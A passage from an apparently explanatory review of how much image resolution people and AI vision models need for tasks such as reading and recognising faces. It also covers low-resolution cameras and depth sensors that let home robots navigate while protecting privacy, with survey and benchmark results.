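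Describing a person's vision to a model does change its answers when the task has an obvious rule. Chen used the published results of 56 of the people with low vision in Xiong's reading study. Chen gave the models each person's acuity, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis, and had them read sentences labelled with their print size. The models mostly stopped reading at the stated acuity. None predicted people's reading limits better than a rule that copied the acuity, and that rule was wrong by 0.15 logMAR on average. A simple statistical formula using the same three facts could partly predict who read worse than their acuity suggested, but the models did not do so reliably.

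Chen then filtered the images to simulate each person's vision loss, based on their acuity and contrast sensitivity. For five of seven models, the average predicted reading limit was then within about 0.1 logMAR of the actual one. For individuals, the errors were still 0.09 to 0.19 logMAR larger than those of the simple rule. A likely reason is that the filter doesn't simulate holes in the visual field, which also limited Xiong's predictions.

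Models are better at estimating how a group of people would do. When Chen asked three leading models how accurately people with each acuity would name the objects, the loss of accuracy they estimated was 80 to 98 per cent of the real loss. Such estimates might help a designer decide what to test first, but they do not show which individuals will have trouble.

### Using human thresholds for machines

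The geometry is the same for people and machines, so the formula for pixels across an object works with any camera, as long as the number of pixels needed comes from tests of the program that will use the picture.

Tasks also seem to rank in the same order of difficulty for general-purpose models. *VisualOverload* (2025) shrank crowded pictures from about 3,840 × 2,160 pixels to as few as 640 × 480 and found that reading text suffered most. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), blur lowered an older model's score for reading text in pictures from 58 to 54 per cent but barely changed its scores on science questions. When *Res-Bench* (2025) increased the width of pictures from 112 to 1,344 pixels, a model's accuracy on one kind of question rose from 24 to 63 per cent, while its accuracy on another stayed between 63 and 71 per cent.

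Strangers' faces are the main exception. People need far more detail to identify them than to recognise household objects, but specialised software can often identify a face from about as many pixels as a general model needs to name an object. A privacy camera therefore has a much smaller safety margin than one would expect from the results for human viewers.

More pixels do not always help a machine. *Task-Aware Resolution Optimization for Visual Large Language Models* (2025) found that the best picture size depended on the task, and that performance could fall with larger pictures as well as smaller ones. In *HueManity* (2025), GPT-4.1 read characters hidden in patterns of coloured dots. Its accuracy rose from 34 to 49 per cent when the researchers shrank the pictures from 900 to 300 pixels, probably because shrinking smoothed out the dots. Blurring the blocky portrait of Lincoln helps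 people recognise him for a similar reason.

Designers need to measure the threshold for each combination of model, task and image-processing service, using the same pictures at several sizes. Letters are a convenient first test, but a chart of rotated Es would be a poor choice. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) notes that these models are weak at judging orientation, so a low score might have little to do with resolution. The test should also offer "not enough detail" as an answer and count confident mistakes separately.

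A privacy test also needs repeating, because face-matching software keeps improving and someone could run next year's version on pictures recorded today.

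## AI systems designed to see in low resolution

Future face-matching software can't use detail that a camera never recorded. This is one of the main reasons some engineers want household robots to see only coarsely. *Real-Time Privacy Preservation for Robot Visual Perception* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a news story about a Roomba robot vacuum that took pictures of a woman on the toilet, screenshots of which ended up on Facebook. Tatar (2026) reported a flaw that exposed live camera feeds, microphone audio and home maps from thousands of robot vacuums until the manufacturer patched it (*DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access*). Corbett (2026) warned that hackers may still be able to access the data robot vacuums collect (*Robot Vacuums Have A Big Problem With Privacy*).

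A low-resolution camera records much less data for a thief to steal. A colour picture of 16 × 16 pixels fills 768 bytes before compression, while one of 640 × 480 fills 921,600. Small pictures can also take less computation to process. Vision-language models split each picture into pieces called visual tokens, and more tokens require more computation. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *VisionThink* that a phone photograph of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels becomes 2,678 tokens in one such model, Qwen2.5-VL. Halving the width and height removes about three-quarters of the tokens.

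### Coarse capture and later blurring

With capture-time low resolution, the sensor records only a coarse image, so no sharp image ever exists. A device that records a sharp image and blurs it afterwards may produce a picture that looks identical, but it holds the sharp image in memory for at least a moment. Huang and colleagues point out that an intruder who controls the device during that moment can copy the sharp image. If a remote server does the blurring, the sharp image must also be sent there, a risk that *To image, or not to image* (2022) describes.

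Sending a summary of a picture instead of the picture itself does not reliably protect privacy. Many recognition programs first convert an image into a list of numbers describing its edges and shapes, and Ryoo and colleagues cite researchers who reconstructed much of the original image from such numbers.

Some designs remove information even earlier, before the light reaches the camera's sensor. *Privacy-Preserving Image Acquisition Using Trainable Optical Kernel* (2021) describes an optical filter that engineers train together with the recognition software. In one test, it removed 65 per cent of the information about people's gender but only 7 per cent of the information about whether they were smiling. The camera in *To image, or not to image* uses optics to erase every object outside a chosen class, partly because degrading the whole picture could be unacceptable in uses such as self-driving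 cars. Both designs keep more useful detail than uniform blur, but engineers must decide in advance what counts as sensitive.

Most experiments on low-resolution capture simulate it by shrinking sharp pictures, which is convenient but leaves out the noise and other faults of a real low-resolution sensor.

### What people want a robot to see

Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two online surveys for *Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* to find out how much visual detail people would let a robot capture. The first had 62 participants with an average age of 27. Of these, 66 per cent would not let a robot clearly scan everything in their private spaces, and 78 per cent were uncomfortable with robots capturing clear images of private information. Participants preferred a robot that captures low-resolution images to one that captures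 sharp images and blurs them afterwards.

They also looked at a face and an identity card at six resolutions, from 384 × 384 pixels down to 8 × 8. Most considered 32 × 32 or less acceptable, but they tended to prefer 16 × 16 or less. These answers show what looks private to a human viewer, but software may still identify the person pictured.

The second survey asked 149 participants to judge still pictures from a robot's journeys through offices, living rooms and other indoor places. Each journey brought the robot close to a face, a passport, a credit card or a private chat on a screen. For each picture, participants chose the highest resolution at which it would contain no private information. The most common answer was 32 × 32 when the robot was more than 3 m from the private item and 16 × 16 when it was about 1 m away. At 30 to 45 cm, most chose 16 × 16 or 8 × 8. When participants were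 asked whether private information would be recognisable, 32 × 32 was the most common answer at all but the closest distance.

Huang and colleagues therefore propose a rule that lowers the camera's resolution as the robot approaches something private. Cautious users could have the resolution drop at about 1 m, and others only at close range. They describe how to add the rule to their existing navigation system, but do not report how often a robot using the rule reached its goal.

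The survey supports this rule's direction, lowering resolution as the robot gets closer, more strongly than its exact settings. A face looks about eight times as wide from 37 cm as from 3 m. To keep the same number of pixels on the face, a camera that records 32 pixels across its view at 3 m would have to record only 4 at 37 cm. The resolutions participants chose fell by a factor of two to four, but they could not choose fewer than 8 pixels. Participants were also mostly young adults looking at still images, with no robot coming towards them.

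### Recognising activities from 192 pixels

In 2016, before these surveys, Ryoo and colleagues tested whether software could recognise activities in videos of 16 × 12 pixels. They trained it on many slightly shifted copies of each video. The table compares their results with the best ones they cite for videos of 320 × 240 pixels.

| Videos | 320 × 240 | 16 × 12 |
|---|---|---|
| People interacting with a robot, seen by the robot | 96.7% | 96.4% |
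| Activities filmed from a camera on a dog | 73.0% | 67.4% |
| 51 kinds of action, mostly from films | 57.2% | 28.7% |

The coarse videos worked almost as well as the sharp ones when there were only a few activities to tell apart and those activities looked very different. With 51 kinds of action, using the coarse videos cut accuracy in half. A robot that only has to notice someone waving at it might therefore manage with 192 pixels, but one that has to follow whatever people do at home probably could not.

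Faces in these videos covered at most 5 × 7 pixels and often only 2 × 2. The best software at the time identified 50 to 60 per cent of faces at 16 × 16 pixels when choosing among 180 people, so Ryoo and colleagues expected that it would be difficult to identify people reliably from their videos. Face-matching software has improved a good deal since.

Other groups continued this work. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2022 neural network for very coarse videos and a 2023 system that uses RFID, the radio technology in contactless tags. A 2019 project applied the idea to robots, using images of 15 × 15 pixels. More recently, researchers have tried to label every part of a room, which a robot needs in order to navigate to a particular piece of furniture.

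### Finding furniture with 256 pixels

The 2025 method by Huang and colleagues turns a 16 × 16 colour picture into a map of 384 × 384 points, each labelled as floor, wall, chair or another category. One network enlarges the picture and another labels it. Training the two networks together in the usual way gave worse results than training only the labelling network. The researchers attribute this to the enlarging network learning to add realistic detail that did not match the room, so they added a third network during training that evaluated the enlarged picture and its labels as a pair. This favoured pictures in which objects were easy to tell apart, even if the pictures looked less real.

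Researchers score such maps by how much they overlap with the correct map. For each category, they divide the area that both maps assign to it by the area that at least one of them assigns to it. If the software labels 100 points as sofa, the correct map also labels 100, and 60 points are in both, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. The average score over all categories is called the mean intersection over union.

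On a standard collection of indoor photographs, the method scored 0.31, compared with 0.42 for the best network given sharp pictures. Networks trained only on sharp pictures scored no more than 0.07 on the coarse ones, so a designer can't simply attach a coarse camera to existing software. Coarse pictures also took longer to process. Enlarging and labelling one took 57 milliseconds, while a standard labelling network needed 7.5 milliseconds for a sharp picture.

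The researchers also tested 130 pictures at several sizes. Each picture contained a face, a bank card, a passport or a private chat, and an AI model judged whether the private information was readable.

| Picture size | Overlap score | Pictures with no readable private information |
|---|---|---|
| 384 × 384 | 0.36 | 27% |
| 32 × 32 | 0.30 | 66% |
| 16 × 16 | 0.27 | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 0.16 | 100% |

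16 × 16 looks sensible here, because 8 × 8 greatly reduces accuracy without improving privacy on this measure. But the measure is lenient. When the model only had to detect whether a picture contained private information, it flagged 52 per cent of the 16 × 16 pictures, sometimes because the outline of a card was still visible. The test also did not check whether face-matching software could identify which member of a household was in a picture.

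In one trial, a real robot searched for a sofa, a chair, a table or a painting. It turned in a full circle and took ten pictures. If it did not find the target, it drove along the middle of the visible floor and tried again. It reached the target in 34 of 40 attempts (85 per cent) with 16 × 16 pictures and in 37 (92.5 per cent) with sharp ones. The difference could easily be due to chance. Two competing methods for coarse pictures succeeded 25 and 26 times.

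These results are better than the human estimates would suggest. In a 60-degree view 16 pixels wide, a chair 3 m away covers only two or three pixels, and people need about 20 to recognise an isolated household object. The robot could use colour and the layout of the room, had to find only one known target at a time, and could drive closer. An attempt counted as a success once points labelled as the target filled more than 40 per cent of the picture, so the success rate does not account for collisions. The trial tested whether coarse pictures are useful, but the robot did not have the protection of a coarse sensor, because its camera recorded sharp pictures that software then shrank.

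### Sharp cameras that hide or skip detail

Choi and colleagues take the opposite approach, keeping the camera sharp and hiding chosen objects. The user writes a rule, for instance that no picture of a person may show the face. A detection program looks for faces in each frame, and the software blurs them before passing the frame on. It also calculates a minimum probability that every frame so far has obeyed the rule:

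$$G_k=G_{k-1}\times p_k$$

Here *G_k* is the guarantee after frame *k*, and *p_k* is the minimum probability that the new frame obeys the rule. If the guarantee was 0.8 and the new frame's probability is 0.7, the guarantee drops to 0.56.

Choi and colleagues report that the method hid an average of 97 per cent of people in test videos and consistently more than 80 per cent of private objects such as licence plates in driving scenes. When hiding one type of object, it processed about 6 frames a second on an ordinary processor and 14 on a graphics chip. Hiding more types takes longer, and hiding many objects makes it harder to detect the others.

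A long recording is difficult to guarantee because the formula's guarantee can only fall as frames are added. Keeping it above 0.8 for ten minutes at 6 frames a second requires an average probability of about 0.99994 per frame. The real chance of success may be higher, because a program that finds a face in one frame will usually find it in the next, but even one missed frame leaves a sharp face in the recording.

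A robot that hides only sensitive objects keeps a sharp view of everything else, including small obstacles and printed labels. One demonstration used an indoor robot that hid people, laptops and medicines. But someone has to list the sensitive objects, and the camera records anything missing from the list in full detail, whereas a coarse sensor blurs everything.

Other systems start with a coarse picture and process more detail only when needed. VisionThink, by Yang and colleagues, first receives a picture with a quarter of the pixels, then outputs either an answer or a request for the full picture. Over nine tests, it scored slightly higher on average than the original model did with full pictures, while using about 51 per cent of the visual tokens. When the original model received only the small pictures, its score for reading charts fell from 80 to 63, but its score for questions about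 everyday scenes stayed at about 69.

Training the model to request the full picture only when needed was difficult. Without a penalty for requests, it always requested the full picture. When Yang and colleagues penalised correct answers that had used the full picture, the model stopped requesting it, because it could sometimes guess correctly from the small one. They solved this by penalising direct answers to questions that the model seldom got right from the small picture. A robot also needs to detect when it can't see enough, and some current models do this poorly. In Vohra and Xu's tests, Gemini often gave confident wrong answers when a picture lacked detail.

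VisionThink reduces computation but does not protect privacy, since the high-resolution image exists throughout. A more private version would need a second, high-resolution camera that stays off until it is needed, based on what the low-resolution camera picks up. Ryoo and colleagues suggested this in 2016 for emergencies.

### A home robot with a 60-degree view

The human results are a starting point for deciding how many pixels a home robot needs. If its camera has a 60-degree view, the number of pixels across is 3,600 divided by the MAR in arcminutes. The first acuity in the table comes from Pelli's maze and the others from Wu's survey. The last column uses the corrected survey thresholds.

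| Task | logMAR | Pixels across | Pixels across, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | 2.0 | 36 | – |
| See which seats are taken | 1.24 | 207 | 56 |
| Recognise a friend's face across a table | 0.89 | 464 | 250 |
| Read newsprint at 40 cm | 0.32 | 1,700 | 3,000 |

A square image detailed enough for reading newsprint would thus have more than 2,000 times as many pixels as one for avoiding obstacles. A single camera that can do every task on the list would also record almost everything its owner might want to keep private.

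The 16 pixels that people in the surveys preferred correspond to about logMAR 2.35, which is coarser than the level at which people walking with blurred vision in Pelli's study began to have trouble. Huang's robot still reached most of its targets, but it stopped to look around and was heading for large objects. People who are walking also have to avoid narrow poles and table legs.

These figures are for human vision, so designers should test them on the robot's own software rather than treat them as specifications. The requirement for newsprint may be lower, since at about 1,150 pixels across, the letters would be just large enough for some current models to read.

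A threshold for doing a task well is a poor guide to preventing it, and for faces, confusing the two could do harm. A person needs an estimated 464 pixels to recognise a friend in daily life, but a camera with 300 pixels can still reveal people's identity. Viewers in experiments recognised more than half of familiar faces at only 7 pixels wide, and a camera with 46 pixels across its view records a face in that much detail from across a table 1 m wide. A designer who wants to protect identity needs to know the lowest resolution at which any person or program ever recognises a face.

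### When the robot comes closer

A limit on the number of pixels protects identity only beyond a certain distance. If a face *w* metres wide becomes identifiable when it covers *n* pixels, a camera with *N* pixels across a view of *W* degrees reaches that point at roughly

$$d\approx\frac{57.3\,w\,N}{n\,W}$$

The next table assumes a face 16 cm wide and a 60-degree field of view. Friends may recognise a person whose face is 7 pixels wide, and small face-matching networks can pick out a stranger about half the time when the face is about 16 pixels wide.

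| Pixels across the view | Face is 7 pixels wide at | Face is 16 pixels wide at |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 34 cm | 14 cm |
| 36 | 78 cm | 34 cm |
| 207 | 4.5 m | 2.0 m |
| 464 | 10 m | 4.4 m |

With 16 pixels, the robot would almost have to touch a stranger's face to record enough to identify them. With 36 pixels, a person who bends down to pick up the robot may be recognisable to friends. With 207 pixels, a stranger is potentially identifiable from across a small room.

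These distances probably overstate how hard it would be to identify people in their own homes, because software would only have to tell a few family members apart and could combine many frames from a moving robot.

Very coarse pictures can also be physically dangerous. In a 60-degree view 16 pixels wide, each pixel covers 225 minutes of arc. On the Minnesota walkway, volunteers who could see detail a fifth that size still missed a step down on more than a third of trials. A robot that relied on a 16-pixel-wide view alone could easily drive off the top of a staircase.

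The camera could also miss a person in distress. An adult lying on the floor 3 m away covers about 8 pixels from head to foot and one or two from front to back. Software might detect a new long shape, but the face would be smaller than a pixel, too small to show whether the person was in pain, asleep or looking for something under the sofa. Watching for longer would help, since someone who has collapsed does not get up.

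Even a low error rate causes trouble when a robot is watching all day. In Ryoo's most successful test, the software mislabelled 3.6 per cent of clips. At that rate, a robot that classified one clip a minute would make about two mistakes an hour. If many of these were false alarms about falls, the owner would probably switch the alarm off.

### Adding a depth sensor

A depth sensor measures how far away each point is without recording its colour, so it can detect stairs and furniture but not the writing on a letter. In *Privacy-Preserving Semantic Segmentation from High-Resolution Depth and Ultra-Low-Resolution RGB*, Huang, Daniel and colleagues (2026) combined depth pictures of 640 × 480 pixels with colour pictures of only 16 × 12. They trained their software on ScanNet, a collection of indoor scenes, and also tested it on another such collection without retraining. The table gives the overlap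 scores.

| Input | ScanNet | Unfamiliar collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp colour and sharp depth | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Coarse colour and sharp depth | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Sharp depth only | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Coarse colour only | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Most of the score came from depth, and the coarse colour pictures added only 0.03 or 0.04. The first two rows come from different networks, so the small lead for coarse colour on ScanNet does not mean that blur helps. Sharp colour was still clearly better on unfamiliar rooms, which are more like a customer's home. How the software combines the two kinds of picture also matters. Even after retraining, an existing network did worse with depth and coarse colour together than another network did with depth alone.

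The colour pictures are useful because many objects have similar shapes. In *Depth-Only Open-Vocabulary 3D Semantic Segmentation For Privacy-Preserving Robotic Applications*, Huang, Pan and Bennewitz (2026) tried to do without colour. Their method analyses rotated, resized and mirrored copies of a scene, keeps the labels that stay the same and revises the doubtful ones. This improved the results, but a depth sensor can barely detect some things, such as a painting that hangs flat on a wall.

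In the study that combined depth with coarse colour, Huang and colleagues tested what private information software could recover from the pictures. The software correctly read 331 of 384 pieces of text in sharp colour pictures of bank cards, passports and chats, but none in the depth or coarse colour pictures. Reconstructing a sharp picture from depth and coarse colour together did not make any text readable either. Software also identified hair colour, eye colour and the presence of glasses with 95 per cent accuracy from sharp colour pictures, but could not identify any of these from depth or coarse colour.

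That is good evidence about documents but weaker evidence about people. A detailed depth picture records the shape of a nose and chin, and some phones already recognise their owners by the shape of their faces. The researchers did not test whether software could identify anyone this way. Huang, Pan and colleagues acknowledge in their user study that the privacy of depth pictures may depend on how much detail the sensor records. A designer could limit that detail too, since a robot needs a person's location but not the shape of their face.

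The researchers also tried the combination on a real robot, which had to find six pieces of furniture and doors in a room. It found five and missed one of two chairs. It also proposed two places to look for a table where there was none.

### Changing the resolution or the sensor

Tying resolution to distance would deal with the approaching robot more directly. To keep the number of pixels on a face constant, the camera has to lower its resolution in proportion to the distance as the robot gets closer. This suits a robot looking for furniture, because a sofa also fills more of the view at close range and needs fewer pixels per degree, but it doesn't suit a robot that needs to read a medicine label, which has to be both close and sharp.

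The robot also needs the distance to the private thing before it takes the picture. A depth sensor could supply the distance to the nearest surface without identifying it. But people move, and someone walking toward the robot at 1.2 m/s gets from 3 m to 1 m away in less than two seconds. Setting the resolution in software also creates a security risk, because an intruder who controls the software can raise the resolution again. A fixed coarse sensor avoids this risk because no command can make it record more pixels than it has.

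Using a separate sensor for each task avoids some of these compromises. A downward-pointing distance sensor can stop the robot at the top of the stairs, a depth sensor or a bumper can handle obstacles, and a low-resolution colour camera can detect people and furniture. For reading, the robot could have a camera with a narrow field of view, behind a cover that the owner opens by hand. At the resolution needed for newsprint, a 10-degree view needs only about 280 pixels across and shows 7 cm of a page from 40 cm away.

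The cover would be essential because the picture would be just as revealing with a narrower view. From 2 m away, the same camera would put about 130 pixels across a face, enough for current software to identify almost anyone in its database if the picture is good. A physical cover also lets everyone in the room see whether the sharp camera is in use.

Adding sensors also adds kinds of data that can be stolen. The DJI flaw that Tatar describes exposed sound and maps as well as video, and a voice can identify someone whose face covers a single pixel. A privacy test should therefore give the identification software all of the robot's recordings together, because a good result for the low-resolution camera alone would not show that the robot is private.
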